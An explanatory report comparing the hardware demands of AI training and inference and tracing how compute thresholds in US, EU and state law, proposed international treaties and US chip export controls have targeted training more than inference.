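# Training and inference compute as a basis for controlling AI hardware

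## What do training and inference ask of a chip?

Training adjusts an AI model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, by running data through the model and correcting its errors. Inference runs the model with its weights fixed to produce an output, such as an answer or a piece of code. Developers do both on much the same hardware, chips that multiply large tables of numbers quickly. The most common of these are Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs). Governments that restrict the trade in these chips have often targeted training and restricted inference less, so it matters how much the two differ in what they need from a chip.

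Llama 3 70B, which Meta released in 2024, is a convenient model for working out the differences between training and inference because its design is public, so anyone can check the calculations. It has 70 billion weights, also called parameters. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip, is a suitable one to pair with it, although newer chips are faster. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) lists the H100 with 80 gigabytes (GB) of memory, which it can read at 3.35 terabytes (TB) a second, and a peak speed of about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers.

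### A training step

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each training step processes a batch of text, about 4 million tokens for Llama 3 70B, in three phases.

In the forward pass, the chips run the tokens through the model's layers in order. Each layer multiplies the numbers that represent the tokens, called activations, by its tables of weights and passes the result to the next layer. At the end, the model outputs a probability for each possible next token at every position in the text. The software compares these probabilities with the token that actually comes next in the text and computes the loss, a single number that measures how far off the predictions were.

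The backward pass goes through the layers in reverse. For each table of weights, the chips compute how the loss would change if those weights changed (the gradient). They also compute how the loss would change if the layer's input changed, and use the result to find the gradient for the layer before. *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a chapter of the 2025 online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by Jacob Austin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, lists the multiplications these calculations require. There are two for every one in the forward pass, each as large as the original.

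The optimizer update comes last and changes the weights. The usual optimizer, Adam, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares, and uses them to set how far the weight moves. This takes little arithmetic but a lot of reading from and writing to memory. For that reason, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, expect memory speed to limit the update, even though the rest of the training step depends mainly on arithmetic.

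Pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, repeats this step over a very large amount of text. Pretraining Llama 3 70B took about 15 trillion tokens, or about 3.75 million steps at 4 million tokens a step.

### A request to a finished model

Language model inference has two stages. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once and produces the first token of its answer. In decode, it generates the rest of the answer token by token, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next.

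Serving software stores some intermediate results for each token, its "keys" and "values", in a key-value cache. *What is your GPU*, a guide from the Belgian chip research institute imec, explains that without the cache, the program would have to reread the whole text for every new token, and the chips would spend their time repeating the same calculations. Prefill fills the cache. Each decode step then feeds in only the newest token, reads the cache for everything that came before, and adds one entry.

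Training and inference both include a forward pass. Prefill does the same arithmetic as the forward pass of a training step, but only training continues with a backward pass and an optimizer update. Decode has no counterpart in pretraining. According to an article in ACM Queue, a magazine for software engineers, this is because the full text exists from the start in pretraining, so the chips can work on every position of a sequence in parallel. During decode, when the model writes its answer, it has to finish each token before it can begin the next.

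Two other kinds of work use the same parts in different proportions. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model produces attempts called rollouts, a scoring system grades them, and the optimizer uses the scores to update the weights. Producing a rollout is inference, so a single RL job includes both training and inference. Test-time compute is the computation a model uses to answer a question, for example to generate thousands of tokens of reasoning before the answer. Most of this computation is decode.

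### Counting the operations

Engineers count computing work in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A forward pass costs about 2 FLOP per weight for each token, because the chip does one multiplication and one addition with every weight, as an essay titled *Inference Arithmetic* explains. The backward pass, with its two multiplications for each one in the forward pass, adds 4. With *N* for the number of parameters and *D* for the number of training tokens, this gives two rules of thumb:

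- Training costs about 6 × *N* × *D* FLOP in total.
- Inference costs about 2 × *N* FLOP for each token the model reads or writes.

*Transformer math*, a guide from the open research group EleutherAI, credits the training formula to papers by OpenAI and DeepMind on how models improve with scale. Those papers also report experiments that tested the formula.

Both rules ignore attention, the operation by which each token draws on the tokens before it. Attention takes more compute as the text gets longer. The textbook's chapter *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* estimates the ratio of attention compute to all other compute as the text length divided by eight times the model's width. Llama 3 70B has a width of 8,192, so attention adds about 6% at 4,096 tokens and would double the total at about 65,000. Mixture-of-experts models need a different correction because they send each token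 through only a few of their many sub-networks. For these models, *N* is the number of parameters each token uses. Mixtral 8×7B, for example, has 46.7 billion parameters and uses 12.9 billion of them on any one token.

For Llama 3 70B, the training formula gives 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. No cluster sustains its chips' peak speed through a large run, and 40% of peak is a reasonable assumption. An H100 at 40% does about 4 × 10^14 operations a second. One chip would need 4.4 million hours, or about 500 years, and 10,000 of them would need 18 days if the work divided perfectly. How To Scale Your Model's *Training LLaMA 3 on TPUs* does the same calculation for 8,960 of Google's TPU v5p chips and gets 44 days.

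Inference on the same model takes 140 billion FLOP per token, so the FLOP used to train it could process about 45 trillion tokens, enough for 45 billion answers of a thousand tokens each. That is three times the number of tokens in the training data. The ratio is the same for any model to which both rules apply, because it is 6 divided by 2. Generating those 45 trillion tokens could take far more than the 4.4 million chip-hours used for training, however, because decode usually leaves most of a chip's arithmetic units idle.

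### What has to fit in memory

Training also needs far more memory per parameter than inference. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) breaks down the 16 bytes used in a common set-up: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise master copy of the weight, and 8 for Adam's two averages. The master copy is needed because a single update is often too small to change a 16-bit number. Inference needs only the weight, which takes 2 bytes at 16 bits or 1 byte at 8 bits.

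For Llama 3 70B the difference looks like this:

| Held in memory | Training | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 140 GB, plus a 280 GB master copy | 140 GB (70 GB at 8 bits) |
| Gradients | 140 GB | none |
| Adam's averages | 560 GB | none |
| Saved activations | about 21 TB for a batch of 4 million tokens | negligible |
| Key-value cache | none | 1.3 GB per request at 4,096 tokens, 43 GB at 128,000 |

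The first three rows come to 1.12 TB for training, which would fill the memory of fourteen H100s. Two H100s can hold the 16-bit weights for inference. The largest item by far is the activations, which the chips save during the forward pass for use in the backward pass. How To Scale Your Model estimates 21 TB for a scheme that saves only four sets of activations per layer and recomputes the rest. The amount grows with the batch, so a developer with little memory can save fewer activations and recompute more, or process the batch in smaller pieces.

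The 16-byte figure is more a convention than a fixed requirement. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) traces it to the paper that introduced ZeRO, a method of spreading this data over many chips. ZeRO reduces the amount each chip holds but not the total, which other methods do cut. *FlashOptim* (Gonzalez Ortiz, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reduces it from 16 bytes to 7 by storing the master copy and Adam's averages more compactly, and to 5 by also discarding each gradient as soon as the optimizer has used it. Tests of the method, which included further training of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, measured no loss of quality. Activations can also be compressed. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports that keeping some of them in 8-bit form saves about 16 GB per GPU when training DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model. Storage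 per weight has also shrunk in inference, where Patel and Singh describe methods that use three or four bits, half a byte or less.

The key-value cache grows during inference. Its size per token is 2 (a key and a value) × the number of layers × the number of key-value heads × the size of each head × the bytes per number. For Llama 3 70B that is 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2, or about a third of a megabyte. The cache for one short conversation is small compared with the 140 GB of weights, but the caches for a hundred conversations of 4,096 tokens each, or for three or four requests of 128,000 tokens each, need about as much memory as the weights. Meta had already reduced the cache by having the model's 64 attention heads share 8 sets of keys and values. Without this sharing, the cache would be eight times larger.

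### Arithmetic speed and memory speed

A chip has to load a model's weights from memory before it can multiply them. Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip can read and write its own memory. Whether a job is limited by arithmetic speed or by memory bandwidth depends on its arithmetic intensity, which the textbook's chapter *All About Rooflines* defines as the number of FLOP a job performs for each byte it moves.

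An H100 can do 990 trillion operations a second and read 3.35 trillion bytes from memory in the same time, a ratio of about 295 operations per byte. A job that needs more operations per byte than that keeps the arithmetic units busy and is called compute-bound. A job that needs fewer is memory-bound. Its arithmetic units sit idle while data arrives, so a chip with faster arithmetic would not finish the job sooner.

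In multiplication by weights, a 16-bit weight takes up 2 bytes, and the chip performs 2 FLOP with it for each token. The intensity is therefore 1 FLOP per byte if the chip uses the weight on a single token each time it fetches it, and about 500 if it uses the weight on 500 tokens before fetching the next. This puts the H100's threshold at about 295 tokens at a time.

Training easily clears that threshold because each batch contains millions of tokens. Prefill usually clears it too, because the chips process all the tokens of a prompt together. If two H100s hold Llama 3 70B between them, a prompt of 1,024 tokens requires about 142 trillion FLOP, which takes 72 milliseconds at peak speed. Reading all the weights once takes 21 milliseconds, so arithmetic limits the speed. During decode for a single user, the chips must read the weights again for every new token, which takes the same 21 milliseconds,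 while the arithmetic for that token takes only 0.07 milliseconds. The two chips can therefore generate at most about 48 tokens a second, and their arithmetic units are busy for about one three-hundredth of the time.

The standard remedy is to serve many users at once, so that each weight, once fetched, can be used for all of them. About 300 simultaneous requests would bring the multiplication by weights up to the H100's threshold. The textbook's chapter *All About Transformer Inference* shows how memory limits this approach, using an older 13-billion-parameter Llama model on eight small Google chips. In theory, the system can generate about 200 tokens a second with one request, 659 with eight and 788 with sixteen. At sixteen requests the caches have used up the memory, and the 240 requests needed to occupy the arithmetic units fully would take more than twelve times as much memory as the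 chips have. With a cache one-fifth the size, which later Llama models achieve by sharing keys and values, the same chips could serve 64 requests at about 3,700 tokens a second.

Batching also doesn't raise the intensity of attention. Users share the weights, but each has a separate cache, and the chip must read a user's whole cache to generate each of that user's tokens. In the older Llama design, attention has an intensity of about 1 regardless of the number of users. Sharing keys and values among query heads raises it to about 8 in Llama 3 70B, still far below 295.

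Engineers work to shift these tendencies. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass, so each weight fetched from memory is used for several tokens. Some operators run prefill and decode on separate groups of chips so that neither slows the other down. Mixture-of-experts models do less computation per fetched weight because each sub-network processes only some of the tokens, so even prefill can become memory-bound. The difference between the stages is still large. In Qwen3, a Chinese family of models, decode moves roughly 100 times as many bytes per FLOP as prefill, according to *FengHuang* (2025).

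*Compression Trinity* (2026) describes a gap between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth that widens with each generation of chips. Patel and Singh's figures only partly support this. Nvidia's 2020 A100 could do about 156 operations for each byte it read, and the H100 could do nearly twice as many, but the ratio did not rise again with the newer B200, which can do about 281.

### Why training ties many chips together

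Large training runs use thousands of chips because of the amount of arithmetic they require. *How To Scale Your Model* calculates that 225 TPU v5p chips have enough memory to train Llama 3 70B with its full batch, but that training would take them nearly five years.

Training on multiple chips requires them to communicate, because they all update the same set of weights. In the simplest arrangement, data parallelism, every chip holds a copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. Each chip computes gradients from different text, so before the weights can be updated, the chips have to add all the gradients together and give every chip the sum. This exchange, called an all-reduce, requires each chip to send and receive almost twice the size of the gradients, which is close to 280 GB per chip for Llama 3 70B. A 44-day run of 3.75 million steps has about one second for each step,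 so the chips have to repeat the exchange about once a second throughout the run.

Interconnect bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can exchange data with other chips, is much lower than memory bandwidth. *GPUs for LLMs*, a set of study notes, gives 450 GB a second in each direction for the H100's links to its neighbours, about a seventh of the speed at which it reads its own memory. A chip can send gradients while it computes, so the traffic adds no time if the computation takes at least as long. For data parallelism on the TPU v5p, *How To Scale Your Model* calculates that this requires at least 2,550 tokens per chip in each step, or 850 when the chip uses its links in all three directions. A batch of 4 million tokens spread over 8,960 chips leaves each with only 468, so the chips would spend much of their time waiting for one another.

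Developers get around this by combining several ways of dividing the work. Tensor parallelism splits each table of weights among a few chips, which must swap activations at every layer before any of them can continue. Pipeline parallelism gives different layers to different chips and needs much less traffic, since only the activations at the boundaries between chips move. According to the textbook, splitting each table four ways and the batch about 2,000 ways keeps the arithmetic units busy in the 8,960-chip example. A larger batch would also help, but only to a point, because enlarging an already very large batch adds little information to the gradients.

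Inference also needs links between chips. A model that does not fit on one chip runs on a group of chips that exchange activations for every token. Large mixture-of-experts models need bigger groups, because all the sub-networks have to stay in memory even though each token uses only a few. An operator that separates prefill from decode must also send the key-value cache from one group to the other. But because one user's answer does not depend on another's, two groups that each hold a full copy of the model can serve different users without exchanging anything, even on different continents. In a training run, by contrast, every copy needs the gradients from all the others before the next step can start.

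### How US rules measure a chip

Manufacturers' data sheets list memory bandwidth and interconnect bandwidth in bytes per second. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces US export rules, defines two further measures in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).

Total processing performance, or TPP, is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The official formula counts multiply-and-add steps and doubles them, which gives the same result because data sheets count each such step as two operations. Multiplying by the bit length puts different number formats on one scale. In an example from BIS, a chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with either 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers or 300 trillion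 on 16-bit numbers. If a chip scores differently in different formats, the highest score counts.

The H100's data sheet lists a speed of 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second. That figure assumes sparsity, a trick that skips half of the multiplications when the weights contain zeros in a regular pattern. TPP uses the speed without sparsity, about 989 trillion operations a second. Multiplying 989 by the bit length, 16, gives the H100 a TPP of about 15,800.

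Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, counting only logic silicon made with modern, non-planar transistors. The H100 measures 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is about 19.4.

Neither total processing performance (TPP) nor performance density takes account of memory bandwidth, memory size or the speed of the links between chips. Nvidia's H200 has the same arithmetic speed and chip area as the H100, so it has the same TPP and performance density, but it reads its memory at 4.8 TB a second instead of 3.35. Two H200s could generate up to 69 tokens a second for a single user of Llama 3 70B, compared with up to 48 for two H100s.

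## Why did policymakers aim at training?

Between about 2022 and 2024, a small group of researchers worked out how governments could regulate AI through the chips that developers use, an approach they called compute governance. They looked for a stage in a model's development when a government could see what the developer was doing and step in if necessary, and most settled on the large training run.

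### The case for watching training runs

Much of the reasoning appears in Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) and in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* (2024) by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues. Developers need data, algorithms and computing power. Governments struggle to control data and algorithms because people can copy them easily, whereas chips are physical objects. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, lists the properties that made compute an attractive target. It is detectable, because large training runs need physical sites and a great deal of power. It is excludable, because governments can keep advanced chips from particular buyers. It is also quantifiable, because the number of operations can serve as a rough measure of what a model can do.

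All of this also applies to chips used for inference. Policymakers concentrated on training because of what it does and who can afford it.

A model gets its abilities in training, and inference only puts them to use. Developers' experiments had also shown that a model's loss falls in a regular way as training compute rises, so the size of a run roughly indicated how capable the model would be. A developer chooses the number of parameters (*N*) and training tokens (*D*) before a run begins, so it can calculate the training compute as 6 × *N* × *D* and notify a regulator before the model exists. Total inference compute, by contrast, depends on how many people use the model and for what, which nobody knows in advance.

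Training runs for the most capable models were also few and hard to hide. At 40% of peak speed, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million hours of H100 time, or nearly four months on 25,000 chips. Only a handful of companies could pay for that. Shavit's proposal relied on this scale. Chips would occasionally save a copy of the weights they were working on, developers would keep records of their training runs, and inspectors would compare a sample of chips with the records. If an undeclared run used 1% of a country's AI chips, inspectors who picked 300 chips at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one that took part, but they would almost certainly miss a job that used only two chips.

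Two chips are enough to run a model like Llama 3 70B, so a rule on inference would have to cover single machines, and most of the people it affected would be ordinary users. Some researchers wanted to make cloud companies, which rent out chips, responsible for checking their customers. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes how a rule on inference would affect these companies. Training customers tend to be large and identifiable, and they commit to long jobs. Inference arrives as a stream of small requests, many of them sent by software, and checking each one intrudes on users' privacy far more than checking a training run does. Inference is also what most customers pay for, so restricting it would be expensive and would catch little misuse.

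Policymakers also aimed at training because a rule on training takes effect before there is a model to steal or release. A trained model is a file, and anyone who obtains the file can copy it. Meta let the public download the weights of Llama 3 70B, for example, and no government can recall them now.

These researchers considered training compute an indirect measure of danger. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommended it as an initial filter to pick out the models that deserve a closer look. They also considered other measures, including tests of a model's capabilities and "effective compute", which adjusts the FLOP count for better algorithms. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls training compute "only a very imperfect proxy for risk", because it is a proxy for capability, which is itself an imperfect guide to risk. It recommends using compute to decide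 which models get extra scrutiny, but not in high-stakes decisions about whether a risk is acceptable.

### Thresholds in law

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report to the US government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. The order also covered computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second with network links above 100 gigabits a second. About 100,000 H100s reach that speed at their 16-bit peak, and running at 40% of it they could complete a 10^26 run in a month. The network condition fits training, in which chips constantly exchange gradients. The order did not specify whether fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller body of data, counted towards the total. President Trump revoked the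 order in January 2025.

The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American figure. Llama 3 70B, at 6.3 × 10^24, falls just below it. The law presumes that a general-purpose model above the threshold poses "systemic risk", and its developer must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The count is cumulative. According to the Act's preamble, it includes computation meant to improve the model before deployment, such as pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. Reinforcement learning is not among the examples but fits the description.

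Synthetic data is text that a model writes for use in training, so producing it is inference. The EU therefore counts inference towards the training total if the output helps to build the model, but does not count the inference that users request afterwards.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and is more explicit about later training. The total includes the original run and any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* quotes the law as applying to developers that "trained or initiated the training" of a model above the threshold. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A company that only runs another developer's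 model is outside the definition, however many chips it uses.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also uses 10^26. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 also covered a model made by distillation (training on the outputs of a stronger model) if the computing for it cost more than $5 million. Amendments agreed when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill brought the law close to California's. Illinois has since passed a similar law. All three states' laws deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares them.

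According to Pistillo and Villalobos's *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), lawmakers kept returning to training compute mainly because it is an easy way to identify possibly dangerous systems in advance. Ansari's *Beyond Training* compares the EU AI Act, the revoked US executive order and Britain's non-statutory approach, and finds that none of them contains an obligation that depends on the amount of inference.

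### Treaties that would stop training and allow inference

Some researchers want an international agreement to go much further and prohibit large training runs. The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which Aaron Scher wrote with colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that expects AI far more capable than humans to be catastrophic. The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training (the stages after pretraining, including reinforcement learning) above 10^23 FLOP. People could continue to use existing models. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a facility open to monitoring. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of peak would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so smaller clusters matter little unless their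 owners combine many of them.

An earlier study, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), shows what such a treaty would need. Inspectors first have to know where the AI chips are, so they have to track them from the factory and make sure none leave their declared sites. They can then exclude facilities too small to matter, but have to verify that nobody is using the chips at the remaining sites for a prohibited run.

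One method for that last step is compute accounting. A data centre keeps a register of its jobs, inspectors check that the register is accurate, and the owner then shows that the unverified chip-hours are too few for a violation. A site with 10,000 H100s has about 88 million chip-hours a year. A 10^26 run needs 69 million of them, so the owner can rule one out by accounting for a little over a fifth of the year's hours. A threshold of 10^24 would cover more models, but a run of that size needs only 0.7 million chip-hours. The owner would have to account for more than 99% of the year's hours, which leaves almost no room for error in the checking.

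Checking a register is hard. One way is to repeat some of the declared jobs in a data centre that both sides trust, but Scher and Thiergart call that trust "a tall order". They also discuss limiting the links between groups of chips so that text can get out but gradients cannot. Distributed training is another difficulty, because one run could be split across several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each. Scher and Thiergart assume that governments have strong political will and that their opponents have the resources of a state, and they conclude that most of the mechanisms need years of research before they can be used. They use pretraining thresholds as a stand-in for danger and accept that a future agreement may have to cover post-training or inference.

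Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose another way to slow development without restricting customers' inference. AI companies would log what every chip does and reduce the share used for research on new capabilities. In their example, that share falls from 66% to 20%, and serving customers takes 51%. The proposal distinguishes research from serving customers, so it could restrict inference that a company runs for its own research. Dean and Larsen do not consider their basic accounting method robust enough to verify a slowdown, but they estimate that further auditing could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat.

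### Is capability fixed when training ends?

A training threshold is based on the assumption that a model's capability is fixed once the developer stops updating the weights. This was a reasonable simplification in 2023. Most chatbots began answering immediately, and operators generally used spare chips to serve more people, which did not make the model better at any one task.

Ansari's *Beyond Training* argues that this view no longer holds for frontier models. A model can do better on a hard question if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts. It can also do more when software gives it tools and a lasting memory. The paper suggests that a capability that once took 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 in a system that makes up the difference during inference. The hundredfold reduction is an illustration, not an experimental result.

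Pistillo and Villalobos had already treated extra inference compute as a legal loophole, along with fine-tuning a smaller pretrained model, reusing parts of existing models, and expanding a model after its first training. A cumulative count of training compute like California's can address at least some of the other three, since each involves more training or builds on earlier training. But the count doesn't include inference, so a developer can give a finished model a hundred times more compute per question without changing its training total.

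The computer scientist Sara Hooker argues more broadly that training compute has no stable relationship with risk, and that more compute does not always mean more risk. If she is right, a training compute threshold could fail even ignoring inference, because developers might learn to build equally capable models with less training.

### Frontier models below 10^26

Figures from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, are relevant to that second weakness. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. Some of these models had advanced the frontier. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms and writes that public estimates of Claude's training compute have generally been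 too high.

The figure apparently includes reinforcement learning, which California counts. A forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), reports that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, clarified that the number includes post-training. On that basis, most of 2026's Claude models are not "frontier models" under SB 53, so the duty to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model does not apply to them. Anthropic may well remain a regulated developer, because a single model above the threshold is enough. In a reply to the post, Vladimir Nesov reads the statement as allowing for the possibility that the company's largest models, Fable and Mythos, used more compute.

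This is a poor result for a filter meant to find the most capable models. The threshold may identify the right company but miss several of the models it was supposed to bring under scrutiny. The EU is in a better position because a model has to stay below 10^25 to avoid the presumption, and the European Commission can still designate one below that level if other evidence of its capabilities justifies it.

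Lowering the American threshold to 10^25 would probably bring many of the missing models back in. It would also bring in other developers, because 25,000 H100s can complete a run of that size in under twelve days. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that a definition drawn too broadly unnecessarily regulates fairly harmless models. Any fixed threshold will also become outdated again if algorithms keep improving.

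backslashN calls these figures really bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring compute, since a secret project would need fewer chips than planners had assumed. Nesov replies that the effect on such agreements depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require. He reasons that if Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and newer methods need only a third as much, matching it would still take 10^26, though both inputs are guesses. The 2025 draft's limit of 10^24 would prohibit such a run by a wide margin, but enforcing it would also require the near-complete accounting described above.

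Kaplan was responding to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss and cross each one only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss reflects what a training run achieved, so unlike a FLOP count, it accounts for better algorithms. But Kaplan points out that pretraining loss describes the model before reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to solve scientific problems and write code. He expects a limit on loss would push developers to do more reinforcement learning.

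California's legislators had foreseen part of the problem when they included in SB 53 a finding that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). In November 2026, two weeks before Kaplan's article, the state government recommended baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing during training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

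## Where have US chip rules drawn the line?

Developers know how much computing a training run will take, so a law can require them to report it. Export rules apply earlier, when nobody can be sure what a chip's eventual owner will run on it, so BIS has mostly based its rules on properties of the chip that it can measure beforehand. A chip above the limits needs a licence whatever the buyer wants it for, so the rules restrict both training and inference on the chips they cover. If they restrict one more than the other, it is because the choice of measure determines which kinds of chip stay on sale.

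BIS can also use an end-use control, which requires a licence because of what someone will do with an item. Most of the rules concern China, which is in Country Group D:5, the group of countries under a US arms embargo. BIS treats Macau the same way.

### October 2022: fast chips with fast links

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) introduced the first limits aimed at AI chips, in a new control list entry, 3A090. A chip needed a licence for China only if it met two conditions. Its peak speed multiplied by bit length, a measure almost identical to today's TPP, had to be at least 4,800, and it had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 GB a second or more, counting both directions.

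The interconnect condition, as worded in Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), counted all of a chip's inputs and outputs except its links to volatile memory, which holds the weights and the key-value cache while the chip is running. The condition therefore did not restrict memory bandwidth, which limits decoding speed. For most chips that met both conditions, BIS would review licence applications with a presumption of denial.

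The limits appear to be based on Nvidia's A100. That chip does 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 4,992, and its links run at exactly 600 GB a second. The newer H100 exceeds both limits, with a TPP of about 15,800 and links of 900 GB a second.

Nvidia responded with two chips for the Chinese market, the A800 and the H800. It slowed their links to 400 GB a second without changing their memory bandwidth or their speed on 16-bit numbers. The H800 needed no licence because its links were slow, even though its TPP was more than three times what the rule allowed for a chip with fast links.

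The interconnect condition came closest of all BIS's chip limits to controlling training alone, because training depends far more on traffic between chips than inference does. The H800 sold to Chinese buyers ran as fast as an H100 on any job that fitted on a single chip, and was slower only when chips had to exchange a lot of data.

The 2022 rule also contained an end-use control on supercomputers. BIS defined these as machines that fit within 41,600 cubic feet and can do 100 quadrillion operations a second on 64-bit numbers, or 200 quadrillion on 32-bit numbers. BIS was already measuring the computing power of a whole installation. But the definition uses the number formats of scientific computing, and AI developers mostly use formats of 16 bits or fewer.

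### October 2023: density replaces the links

Within a year, BIS decided that slower links between chips did not restrict AI training enough. A 2023 analysis of the revised rule by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) quotes the agency's view that chips designed below the old limits could "provide nearly comparable AI model training capability". BIS removed the interconnect condition, so a TPP of 4,800 by itself now subjected a data-centre chip to a full licence requirement. The A800 and H800 both exceeded that threshold.

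BIS also wanted to stop buyers from making up for weaker chips by, in its words, "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips", according to Export Compliance Daily's *New China Chip Controls Designed to Target Loopholes, Will Be Continually Updated*. Lowering the TPP limit to 1,600 for all chips would have done this, but CSET points out that it would also have covered discontinued data-centre chips and consumer gaming chips, which the government did not want to control. BIS therefore applied the lower limit only to chips that also had a high performance density, which separates the two groups because newer chips do more operations per square millimetre. Manufacturers could not avoid the limit by mounting several small chips on one circuit board, because BIS counts the board as a single item.

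The rule created two levels of control for data-centre chips. The most powerful need a full licence, which BIS would usually refuse for China. Exporters of some weaker chips must instead notify BIS 25 days before shipping and may go ahead if the agency does not object. Gaming chips never need a full licence, but those with a TPP of 4,800 or more, such as Nvidia's RTX 4090, need the notification.

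Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, fell below all of these limits. It does 148 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 148 × 16, or 2,368. Its silicon is the same size as the H100's, 814 square millimetres, which gives a performance density of about 2.9.

| Limit in the October 2023 rule | Consequence | Why the H20 escaped |
|---|---|---|
| TPP of 4,800 or more | Full licence | TPP is 2,368 |
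| TPP of 1,600 or more and density of 5.92 or more | Full licence | Density is 2.9 |
| TPP from 2,400 to 4,800 and density from 1.6 to 5.92 | Notification | TPP is 32 too low |
| TPP of 1,600 or more and density from 3.2 to 5.92 | Notification | Density is 0.3 too low |

The H20 narrowly avoided needing a notification. It would have needed one if it had performed 150 trillion operations a second, which would have brought its TPP to 2,400. It would also have needed one if its silicon had measured 740 square millimetres or less, which would have brought its density to at least 3.2. BIS counts the whole area of the logic silicon, so Nvidia could lower the density by using a large piece of silicon and disabling many of its arithmetic units.

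The new rules did not limit memory or the links between chips, so Nvidia could give the H20 memory bandwidth of 4 TB a second, more than the H100 has, and keep the H100's 900 GB a second between chips. This made the H20 much better suited to decode than one would expect from its TPP. The new limits mainly restricted work that depends on arithmetic speed, including prefill as well as training.

BIS still justified the rule by the chips' use in training. It wrote that it had to control some chips below the 2022 limits because they were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications", and said the notification band covered chips that a well-resourced buyer could use to train large systems. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo described the aim more broadly as controlling "access to computing power".

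The revision also extended the licence requirement from China and Macau to 43 more countries, and to companies headquartered in D:5 countries wherever they operate. For example, exporting an H100 to a German subsidiary of Tencent, a Chinese company, now required a licence. BIS explained that Chinese companies might otherwise set up servers abroad and keep training their models there. Chinese companies could still rent chips in someone else's data centre, and BIS asked cloud companies how it might restrict this.

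### Memory enters the rules

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips placed right beside the processor, and every leading AI chip depends on it. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added HBM to the control list through *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*. The limit is a bandwidth of 2 GB a second per square millimetre of the stack or its package. Each of the H200's six stacks supplies about 800 GB a second from roughly 110 square millimetres, or about 7 GB a second per square millimetre, so the limit also covers memory far slower than the H200's. BIS could control memory from South Korea because the foreign direct product rule extends US controls to goods that companies make abroad with American technology.

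When BIS announced its control on HBM, it described the memory as critical to both training and inference. But the control excluded memory already packaged with a processor, so it did not affect the H20. It mainly hurt Chinese companies that design their own AI chips and had been buying the memory separately.

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in its last days. According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), the rule would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and for the unpublished weights of closed models. The controls on weights applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure as in President Biden's executive order. The chip limits were based on the total TPP that a buyer or country received, regardless of what the chips were for. In most countries,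 a buyer could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year (about 1,700 H100s) under a simplified procedure, and the limit for a typical country was 790 million TPP over three years (about 50,000 H100s).

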